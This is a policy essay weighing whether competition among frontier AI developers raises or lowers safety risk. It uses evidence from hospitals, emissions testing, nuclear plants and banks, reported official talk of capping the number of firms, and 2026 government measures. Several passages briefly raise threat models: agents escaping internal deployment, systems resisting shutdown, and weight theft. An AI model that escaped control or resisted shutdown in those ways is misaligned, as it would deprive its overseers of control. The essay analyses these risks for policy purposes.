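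After 2006 the relationship reversed. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) analysed more than 400,000 heart attack cases from 2002 to 2008. Before the reform, death rates fell at about the same speed whether an area had many hospitals or few, but afterwards they fell faster where patients had more choice. In areas with four equally sized hospitals, the death rate fell by 0.39 percentage points a year more than in areas with two, compared with an average rate of 13.82%. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the reform prevented about 300 deaths a year. They found no effect when they replaced hospital competition with competition between local secondary schools, which makes it less likely that death rates in densely populated areas were falling faster for other reasons.

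*Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) compares hospitals in 2003 and 2007. It measures concentration as the sum of the squares of the hospitals' market shares, which is 0.5 for two equal hospitals and 0.25 for four. A 10% fall in concentration lowered the death rate from heart attacks by 2.46%, or about a third of a percentage point, without raising hospitals' spending. After the reform, better hospitals gained more patients than worse ones, and patients travelled further to reach them, which is the kind of customer response that the market-discipline argument depends on.

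These two studies examine the same reform and the same main outcome, so they count as less than two independent confirmations. Gaynor and colleagues found no effect on the rate of MRSA, a hospital infection, or on long waits. Without adjustments for patients and staffing, their result for heart attack deaths was statistically significant only when it included deaths after discharge. A commentator for the Health Foundation considered the English studies as rigorous as possible but limited by their reliance on routine administrative data.

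The change in how hospital prices were set could explain why the two markets had opposite effects. Suppose a hospital can spend £100 per patient on either a price cut, which wins it ten more patients, or better care, which wins only two because buyers can hardly see the improvement. A hospital that sets its own prices will cut them. If the government fixes the price, the hospital will improve care instead, because that still wins it two patients. Cooper and colleagues set out this reasoning in the 2010 version of their paper, and add that it holds only if the fixed price is higher than the cost of treating another patient. In California, other researchers found more deaths where hospitals competed at fixed prices, and blamed payments that were too low.

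The buyers and the information available to them changed along with prices, so better information may deserve some of the credit that fixed prices usually get. In the 1990s the buyers were mostly public agencies with tight budgets, and the government published no death rates for individual hospitals until 1999. After 2006 patients chose their hospital. They paid nothing, could get advice from their family doctor and, from 2007, could look up infection and death rates.

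Hospitals in the second market competed for patients having planned operations, but not for heart attack patients. Cooper and colleagues think that competition improved management throughout each hospital, so emergency patients benefited too. But in the 1990s, hospitals may have moved resources away from emergency care to shorten waiting times, which buyers could see. Competition over what customers notice can help or harm the safety work they don't notice, depending on whether improving one also improves the other or both draw on the same budget.

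### When customers want leniency

Fixed prices improve safety only if customers want safety. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private testing facilities. Drivers want their cars to pass, and other people breathe most of the pollution. Facilities with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed.

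Bennett and colleagues argue that the temptation is especially strong where rules restrict price competition, since leniency is then one of the few ways left to attract customers. The same mechanism may have saved lives in English hospitals. They could not compete on price either, but their patients wanted good care rather than an illegal favour, so the hospitals competed on quality of care.

The main doubt about this study is that areas with many facilities might also have cleaner cars, so a higher pass rate may not always mean a more lenient test. Facilities do lose customers after failing their cars, which supports the leniency explanation because it gives them a motive to pass more cars.

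Carmakers may respond to competition in a similar way. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fiercer competition to more cheating on emissions. The researchers measured competition by each carmaker's market share and by the number of similar models available. They needed emissions data from outside the laboratory because Volkswagen had installed devices that detected when a car was being tested and changed how it ran.

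### Reactors under new owners

Nuclear power is a more encouraging example, although it concerns owners' incentives more than the number of rivals. From the late 1990s, US states opened their electricity markets to competition, and price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared measures of safety at these reactors before and after the sales with those at reactors that had not been sold. She found that safety improved after the sales, although some policymakers had feared the opposite.

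A likely reason is that an incident became more expensive for the owner. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) explains that a monopoly with regulated prices may earn its profit on the capital it has invested, however efficiently it runs its plants. An independent producer earns money by selling electricity, so it loses revenue whenever an incident stops the reactor. Benson also cites Davis and Wolfram, who found that the reactors sold into competitive markets used far more of their capacity than those that stayed with traditional utilities.

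The size of the safety improvement is disputed. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai re-examined the data on unplanned emergency shutdowns, corrected what they considered errors of method, and found a much smaller effect. When they left out 2008 and 2009, it was no longer statistically significant. Hausman responded to their criticisms in *Comment* (2019). She had been more cautious in her summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), where she wrote that safety had not declined and might have improved. The evidence that the sales did no visible harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that they helped.

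Emergency shutdowns are also an ambiguous measure of safety. A well-run reactor needs fewer of them, but an owner who loses money during a shutdown has a reason to keep running a reactor that should be stopped. Hausman measured safety in several ways, which reduces this problem.

The sales created no new reactors, so Hausman's study cannot show the effect of adding places where an accident could happen. A buyer that already ran other reactors might also have brought experience that the seller lacked, in which case consolidation, not competition, would explain part of the improvement.

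### Banks with less to lose

An owner's incentive to avoid failure depends on what the business is worth. The US system of deposit insurance worked well for most of its first fifty years but ran into serious trouble in the early 1980s. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, attributed this to stronger competition, which had reduced the value of a bank's charter (its licence to operate) and so the future profits that its owners would lose if it failed. Banks then held riskier assets and less capital.

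Suppose a bank's charter is worth V. The bank can play safe, or it can take a gamble that has an 80% chance of earning an extra 10 and otherwise destroys the bank. If deposit insurance covers the other losses, the owners compare V with 0.8 × (V + 10) and gamble if V is less than 40. Competition that lowers the charter's value from 60 to 30 would therefore lead the owners to gamble instead of playing safe, even though the gamble itself has not changed.

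Keeley tested his explanation on 85 large bank holding companies, comparing them with one another and over time from 1970 to 1986. The main doubt is that the effect of competition is hard to isolate, because interest rates and regulation also changed greatly in those years.

Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, challenged the view that competition makes banks riskier. They called the evidence "mixed" and described how less competition can increase risk. A bank with few rivals can charge higher interest on its loans, which gives borrowers more reason to take risks and makes the loans riskier.

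The evidence is mixed partly because of poor measurement. Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2005), in *Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, point out that most earlier studies measured either risk or competition well, but not both. In their own data, they found no evidence that competition made banks less stable. Economists have not settled the question since, so banking gives no clear support to either side of the argument about AI.

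Competition can also make a bank both more careful and more likely to fail. In the model from *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking*, stronger competition reduces profit margins, and banks that are closer to failure respond by making safer loans. But lower margins also leave them less able to absorb losses, and this effect is larger. An AI developer with little money could similarly want to be careful but be unable to afford good security.

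Matutes and Vives (2000), in *Imperfect competition, risk taking, and regulation in banking*, use a model that includes the costs a bank's failure imposes on society. The best form of regulation in the model depends partly on how strongly banks compete, so a rule that works when competition is weak may not work when it is strong.

### How frontier AI compares

Across these industries, competition mostly gave customers more of what they wanted and could recognise.

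| Industry | What attracted business | Who bore most of the harm from poor safety | What happened with more competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| English hospitals, 1990s | Low prices and short waits | Patients, who mostly did not choose the hospital | More deaths |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Quality that patients and their doctors could see | Patients, who could choose | Fewer deaths |
| Emissions tests | A pass | The public | More lenient tests |
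| Nuclear power | Electricity at the market price | The owner after a shutdown, the public after a major accident | Better safety or no clear change |
| Banking | Good terms for depositors and borrowers | The owners up to the value of their stake, then insurers and the public | Disputed |

The AI market resembles the market for English hospital care in the 1990s in that customers see little of a developer's safety work and developers set their own prices. Publishing comparable safety records would help customers, but less than it helped patients. Propper and colleagues found that only 29% of the hospital trusts in the lowest tenth for heart attack death rates were still there a year later, even though the average trust admitted more than 300 emergency heart attack patients a year. Serious failures at AI developers are far rarer than heart attack deaths, so a ranking based on those failures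 would mostly reflect luck.

The harm from a loss of control may fall on outsiders, as pollution does. Some customers will prefer a developer whose agents have fewer restrictions, just as drivers prefer a lenient testing station. Better information does not remove this problem, because customers who know about the risk to outsiders may not care about it.

Weight theft is more like a reactor shutdown, because the developer itself loses something valuable. Competition could therefore encourage better protection, as it may have encouraged reactor owners to avoid incidents. But a theft of weights, unlike a shutdown, can go unnoticed.

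Regulation can hold firms to a minimum standard, but only if its enforcers do not depend on the firms' goodwill. A federal agency licenses and inspects every US reactor. In vehicle emissions testing, drivers could choose among private facilities, and more competition among those facilities made enforcement weaker. If AI developers can choose and pay their own auditors, having more auditors could likewise make audits more lenient. A regulator could avoid this by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a common fund.

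A shared limit on the speed of AI development, like those some developers have proposed, would resemble a fixed price because it would remove one way to compete. Developers might then compete harder on reliability, as hospitals with fixed prices competed on care. They might also compete by refusing fewer requests, so a speed limit would work better alongside a minimum standard for safeguards.

Keeley's reasoning implies that the leading developers' enormous value should make them careful, and that a regulator should worry more about a struggling developer with little value left. But a bank that plays safe usually keeps its charter, whereas an AI developer that slows down may lose its position, so a high valuation may not encourage caution. Suppose that, in the earlier example, playing safe brings a 30% chance of losing V to a rival, while the gamble keeps the firm ahead if it succeeds. Playing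 safe is then worth 0.7V and the gamble 0.8 × (V + 10), so the firm gambles however large V is.

### More places to fail, and failures too rare to count

The hospital studies measured deaths per patient. A new hospital does not cause more people to have heart attacks, so better care at each hospital lowers the number of deaths. With AI developers, each new entrant adds another place where control could be lost or weights stolen, and this exposure effect could outweigh any improvement in how carefully each one works.

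Gaynor and colleagues' estimate implies that halving hospital concentration, for example by going from two equal hospitals to four, lowers the death rate by about 16%. Suppose two AI developers each had a 2% chance of a serious failure, and doubling their number also cut each one's chance by 16%. Each developer's chance would fall to about 1.7%, but the chance of at least one failure would rise from 4.0% to 6.6%. To keep the overall chance at 4.0%, each developer's risk would have to halve to about 1%. Nothing in the hospital research suggests that competition has such a large effect on safety.

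Safety is harder to measure when the failures are irreversible disasters, because the usual methods depend on many failures. Economists could detect small changes in heart attack deaths because thousands of patients die every year. Suppose each of 100 reactors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophic accident per year. Over ten years, the chance of no such accident is 90.5%. If competition doubled the risk, that chance would still be 81.9%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether competition had increased the risk.

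Researchers get around this by counting smaller events, such as emergency shutdowns, but competition may not affect these events and catastrophes in the same way. Under pressure from customers, a developer might prevent more small, visible accidents but cut back on work that only matters in a catastrophe, such as testing whether it could shut down a system that resisted. Its accident record would then improve even though the risk of permanently losing control had increased.

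## What US officials reportedly said about limiting the number of firms

A government might limit how many companies may build frontier models so that there are fewer places where a disaster could start. The claim that US officials considered this comes mainly from Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in xAI, Mistral and other AI companies. Andreessen met Biden administration officials in May 2024 and later said they had described such a plan to him.

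### What Andreessen and Horowitz said

In December 2024, Andreessen told the journalist Bari Weiss that officials expected AI to be a game of "two or three big companies working closely with the government", according to the conservative advocacy site MRC Free Speech America (2026). TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reports that he also said officials had told him "flat out" not to fund AI start-ups.

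Andreessen gave a similar account on Joe Rogan's podcast. In the transcript in Grabien's *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*, he recalled plans for a small number of large companies under complete government control. He said officials told him that start-ups could not succeed, and he quoted them as saying, "There's no way that we're going to permit that to happen."

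If Andreessen remembered the wording correctly, officials told him that the government would not permit start-ups to succeed. That would be a plan to limit entry, whereas saying that start-ups could not succeed might only have been a prediction that they would run out of money.

Horowitz's version sounds more like a prediction. In July 2024, two months after the meetings, the two men recorded a podcast explaining why they supported Donald Trump for president. Horowitz said the White House believed that start-ups would not be important and that "only a few companies will be able to field big models", as quoted in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, a highly critical opinion piece. That could be true simply because training costs too much for most companies.

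Fortune (2024) reports that Andreessen, on the same podcast, accused the administration of creating "an OPEC of AI", a reference to the group of oil-exporting countries that limits its members' production. He was criticizing an executive order that Biden had signed in October 2023. The order required companies that trained the largest models to report to the government on their work and safety tests, but no company needed permission to train a model. Andreessen was predicting that the order would lead to a cartel, not reporting that an official had proposed one.

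The investors also recalled arguing that regulating AI as a technology, instead of regulating its uses, might mean banning some kinds of mathematics. They said an official replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and could do the same again. Classification would restrict what people may know and publish, and it could apply regardless of how many companies there were.

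Andreessen had reasons to present the meetings in a bad light. A cap would have hurt his firm's start-ups. The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* reports that he gave at least $4.5 million to groups campaigning for Trump. It also discloses that he and his wife were early investors in The Free Press, which published his interview with Weiss. TechCrunch reports that he helped interview candidates for government jobs after the election.

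Almost a year before the meetings, Andreessen was already arguing that lobbyists wanted AI rules to shield big companies from start-ups and open-source developers (Fortune, 2023). Someone who holds that view may hear a forecast that the industry will have few firms as a plan to limit their number. But Techdirt notes that Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years and that his firm has invested in OpenAI, so a cap might have protected some of his own investments.

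### What other people recall

TechCrunch pointed out in December 2024 that outsiders did not know whom Andreessen had met or how those people remembered the conversation. In the July podcast, the investors said they had met Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and his commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. But Horowitz attributed the views about start-ups to the "inner core of the White House", not to any of the three by name.

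Sam Altman disputed the story. According to TechCrunch, he said he had attended meetings with the administration and other companies but had never heard officials say they would let only a few companies build AI and control what those companies did. His denial covers only the meetings he attended. OpenAI would probably have been one of the protected companies, which gives Altman a reason to deny the plan, but also means officials would likely have told him about it. He had little reason to defend Biden by then, since he was giving $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

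Sullivan remembered his own conversation with Andreessen as having "a very different tone". In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said Andreessen had urged him to consider the benefits of the world running on American AI as well as the dangers, and that he had found this fair. He did not address the alleged cap there, and he may have been describing a different conversation from the one that alarmed Andreessen.

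Sullivan's comments about the future are more informative. Days before leaving office as national security adviser, he told Axios that the power of these private companies would require a new relationship between them and the government. It might consist of regulation and some support, or of "something more ambitious than that", and people he respected were still working out which. He was open to a much closer partnership with AI companies but didn't mention a preferred number of them.

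Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, gave a similar impression in an interview with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times*. He described the administration's work as a foundation for its successors, and said that expecting powerful AI soon was consistent with having no detailed plan for 2027 or 2028. These remarks suggest that the administration had not decided to limit the industry to two or three companies, although a former official might play down an unpopular idea.

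In public, the administration supported competition rather than a cap on the number of firms. In January 2024, four months before Andreessen's meetings, the White House held a listening session on competition in AI. In its summary, the White House (2024) said it was committed to using the whole government to promote competition, including by applying antitrust law to new technologies. The National Security Council, which Sullivan ran, sent representatives to the session, as did the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission.

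The session makes it less likely that the whole administration had agreed on a cap, but some officials could still have privately planned to restrict competition despite the public commitment to it. Antitrust and national security officials often want different things, and an administration can promote competition among companies that use AI models while expecting only a few companies to build them.

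In March 2026, David Sacks, an investor Trump had chosen as his AI adviser, called Andreessen's account "True", according to MRC Free Speech America. Sacks is a political ally who had not served under Biden, so his agreement is not a second witness's account.

The testimony makes it plausible that some officials expected a small industry and wanted close control over it. The claim that they meant to keep other companies out by law depends on the word of one man, who has a strong interest in the matter and whose business partner partly supports his account. The government imposed no such limit in the eight months between the meetings and the end of Biden's term.

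### Reasons for wanting few firms

The remarks that Andreessen and Horowitz attribute to officials concern government control, the poor prospects of start-ups and the power to keep dangerous knowledge secret. They do not include the safety argument for a cap, which is that each extra developer is another place where control of AI could fail or weights could be stolen.

Of the reasons for limiting the number of firms, easier oversight is the closest to what Andreessen reported. Officials can inspect three companies more thoroughly than thirty, and can more easily get three chief executives to agree. This could make both loss of control and weight theft less likely if officials used their influence to improve safety. But they could also use it to make companies work faster, and Axios reports that Biden's senior officials privately cared above all about staying ahead of China.

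In Axios's summary, Sullivan wanted to avoid releasing something with abilities that nobody had anticipated, and he spoke of extremely powerful weapons becoming available to many more people. Axios adds that countries will hack and spy to get whatever they cannot develop themselves. These are concerns about loss of control and theft, but Sullivan did not connect either one to the number of American companies. Researchers such as those at Forethought have made that connection, but that does not show that officials shared their reasoning.

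A forecast that costs will leave only a few developers does not justify a cap. The government need not limit entry if the forecast is right, and if more companies can afford to compete than it predicts, officials need some other reason to stop them.

The forecast has been half right so far. Without a cap on the number of firms, only three or four companies were at the frontier in late 2026, but several others were less than a year behind. Horowitz had mocked officials for apparently never having heard of distillation. The Chinese developers' progress suggests that his criticism was reasonable, although distillation alone has not put any of them in the lead.

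### What the government did in 2026

Trump's administration intervened in developers' business more directly than Biden's had. MRC Free Speech America reports that on 27 February 2026, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He accused Anthropic of trying to make the Defense Department obey the company's terms of service instead of the Constitution.

In June, Anthropic suspended access to two of its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to comply with a national security order. AFP's *No breakthrough in Anthropic talks with Trump administration* (2026) reports that company officials met with the administration the following Monday but were not yet discussing ending the restrictions. Techdirt reports that OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small set of companies at the government's request.

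An executive order created a voluntary review of new models. Developers can submit a model up to 30 days before its public release, according to a separate Techdirt article. The White House then uses classified tests to measure the model's hacking ability and shares the model with federal agencies and trusted companies. The government has not disclosed its criteria or said which models the review covers, though the review will reportedly exclude open models.

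In an essay that Techdirt quotes, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who wrote the Trump administration's first AI strategy, calls the officially voluntary review a "de facto involuntary licensing" system. He argues that no one, including the officials who decide, knows what a company must do to gain approval. He expects those officials to refuse every request for a general release until they have a standard for judging whether a model is safe.

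These measures could keep new companies out in practice. A start-up that cannot find out the rules may struggle to raise money, while a large company can send staff to Washington to negotiate. Techdirt notes that some people similarly argue that the secretive process will give larger companies an advantage.

But the June restrictions fell on Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leaders, rather than on companies trying to catch up. Techdirt also cites reports that Meta refused to let the government examine its models in advance, a refusal that would be impossible under a true licensing system. The restrictions did not last either, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released flagship models in November. A developer that publishes its weights may avoid the review altogether, even though a published model is the only kind that nobody can withdraw.

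A delay for the leaders alone could make the race closer. At the long-run rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, 30 days of progress amounts to about 1.2 points. If every leading company waits 30 days, none loses ground to the others, but a company that refuses gains more than the 0.3 points that separated OpenAI from Anthropic in June.

A restriction on release also leaves much of the danger in place, because the developer can still run the model internally, where its agents may escape, and the weights remain on its computers. The weights may be worth more to a thief during the restriction because no one can legally buy access to anything as good. If the government gives its trusted companies their own copies, rather than just accounts on the developer's system, the review will add places from which the weights can be stolen.

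On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that didn't sign can still build whatever it likes. The accord could become a barrier to entry later if agencies or insurers refused to deal with companies outside it.

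The government has shown that it is willing to intervene by restricting particular models and punishing a particular company, but it has not limited how many companies may train frontier models.

### Powers a cap would need

Congress could require a licence to train models above a certain size and limit the number of licences. Without such a law, a president would have to stretch powers meant for other purposes. Export controls can stop a company from giving foreigners access to a model or its weights. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, lets the president require companies to fill government orders first and to provide information. Neither clearly allows the president to stop an American company from training a model for American customers, and a company he tried to stop would probably sue.

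The government has softer methods too. It can refuse to buy from a company, as it did with Anthropic, or allow the leading developers to merge when antitrust officials would normally object. These methods could reduce the number of developers, but a company with private customers and enough money could keep operating.

### Objections to a cap

Andreessen objects that a cap would concentrate power, both in the chosen companies and in the officials who choose them. The February 2026 dispute between the government and Anthropic shows how these two kinds of power are connected. The government could drop Anthropic because other American companies sold comparable models. With only two developers, dropping Anthropic would have left the government dependent on the other company, which could then have set its own terms. Officials would also have had a stronger reason to force Anthropic to give in.

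A defender of the cap can answer that three companies already dominate, and that a law could require licensed developers to serve all customers on equal terms. Such a law would limit the companies' power over customers, but it would do less to limit the government's power over the companies, because the same government would enforce it.

A cap on the number of developers works best if officials choose the most careful ones, because the safety of the remaining developers can matter more than their number. In February, Trump told agencies to stop using the company that later received the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's summer safety index. His decision concerned what the government would buy, not who could develop AI, but it suggests that an administration might grant licences for reasons unrelated to safety.

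A smaller field would also depend on the judgement of fewer people. Having more developers raises the chance of at least one discovery in the same way that it raises the chance of at least one disaster. If each company has an independent 20% chance of finding an important safety technique in a given year, the chance that at least one finds it is 67% with five companies and 36% with two.

The two remaining companies could hire the researchers from the other three. If this raised each company's chance of finding the technique to about 43%, the two together would be as likely to find it as the five were. Even then, all the researchers would work under two sets of managers, who might both dismiss the right idea. But a discovery at one of five companies helps only if that company shares it, which rivals in a close race may be slow to do.

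The next objection is regulatory capture, in which companies gain control over the agency that is supposed to regulate them. In October 2025, Sacks accused Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed and judged that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive were sincere about the dangers.

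Companies and start-up investors can sincerely hold views about a rule that also serve their financial interests, but their sincerity doesn't show whether the rule is good. A cap on the number of developers deserves particular suspicion because it gives the licensed companies legal protection from new competitors, which is extremely valuable and which they would spend heavily to keep. A regulator would also find it hard to punish them, since closing one of two developers would create a monopoly.

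Congress could reduce this problem by making licences expire after a few years and awarding them again based on published safety criteria. A valuable licence might also make its holder more careful, as valuable charters may have done for banks, but only if the holder believed the regulator would revoke it.

An American cap on the number of developers would not apply to foreign ones. Suppose five American and four foreign developers each have a 2% chance of a serious failure in a given year. Cutting the American developers to two would lower the chance of at least one American failure by more than half, from 9.6% to 4.0%, but the chance of at least one failure anywhere would fall by less than a third, from 16.6% to 11.4%.

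A cap still lowers the total by 5.2 percentage points in the example, almost as much as it would if the foreign companies did not exist, so people who conclude that it would be pointless go too far. But that figure assumes that nobody reacts to the cap. The excluded American companies might move abroad, their staff might join foreign developers, and customers who disliked having only two suppliers might turn to foreign open-weight models. Sullivan wanted Trump to seek a shared framework for AI with China's leader, Xi Jinping, and such an agreement could cover developers that a domestic cap would miss.

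### Rules that leave the number of firms alone

A government could set the same safety and security requirements for every developer of frontier models instead of choosing the companies. The table compares the two approaches, starting with four careful companies that each have a 2% chance of a serious failure in a year and one careless company with a 10% chance. As before, the numbers are illustrative and failures are independent. The requirements reduce each careful company's risk to 1%, and the careless company's risk also falls to 1% if it complies.

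| Policy | Companies remaining | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Four at 2%, one at 10% | 17.0% |
| Cap of two, both careful | Two at 2% | 4.0% |
| Cap of two, one of them careless | One at 2%, one at 10% | 11.8% |
| Uniform rule that all obey | Five at 1% | 4.9% |
| Uniform rule that the careless company ignores | Four at 1%, one at 10% | 13.5% |
| Uniform rule, with the careless company shut down | Four at 1% | 3.9% |

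A good cap on the number of companies and a good rule do about equally well here, but either can fail badly. The cap fails if officials pick the wrong companies, or if the remaining companies take on the dangerous work of those that closed and their risk rises to the break-even point. The rule fails if a careless company can ignore it. The voluntary measures of 2026 have this weakness, because Meta could reportedly decline the review and no court can enforce the accord.

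A uniform rule with real penalties may also reduce the number of companies, because some will be unable or unwilling to comply. Unlike a cap, such a rule excludes companies based on how they behave, so a careful newcomer can still enter.

Such a rule would burden small companies more than large ones. If complying costs $50 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.06% of its annualised revenue of $81 billion, while a company with revenue of $200 million would pay 25%. Regulators could limit the burden by applying the rule only to models above a capability threshold, since few small companies train such models. Because a small company that does train one can cause as much harm as a large one, public money for its security would be better than an exemption.

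Such rules are better suited to preventing weight theft than loss of control. An inspector can check who has access to the weights, how the network is separated from the internet and whether the company follows its own procedures, although experts disagree about what would stop the most capable states from stealing the weights. Nobody knows yet which precautions would reliably keep a much more capable system under control, so a company might obey every rule and still lose control of one. In Gan's model, labs that are required to spend more on safety still race unless a common rule limits their speed.

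The best argument for a cap over uniform rules is that officials can count companies without knowing how to make AI safe, and can see whether a company has closed more easily than whether its safeguards work. But they would still have to decide which companies count as frontier developers and monitor those that remain. Two companies with weak safeguards and most of the country's chips could be more dangerous than five that had to meet a demanding standard.
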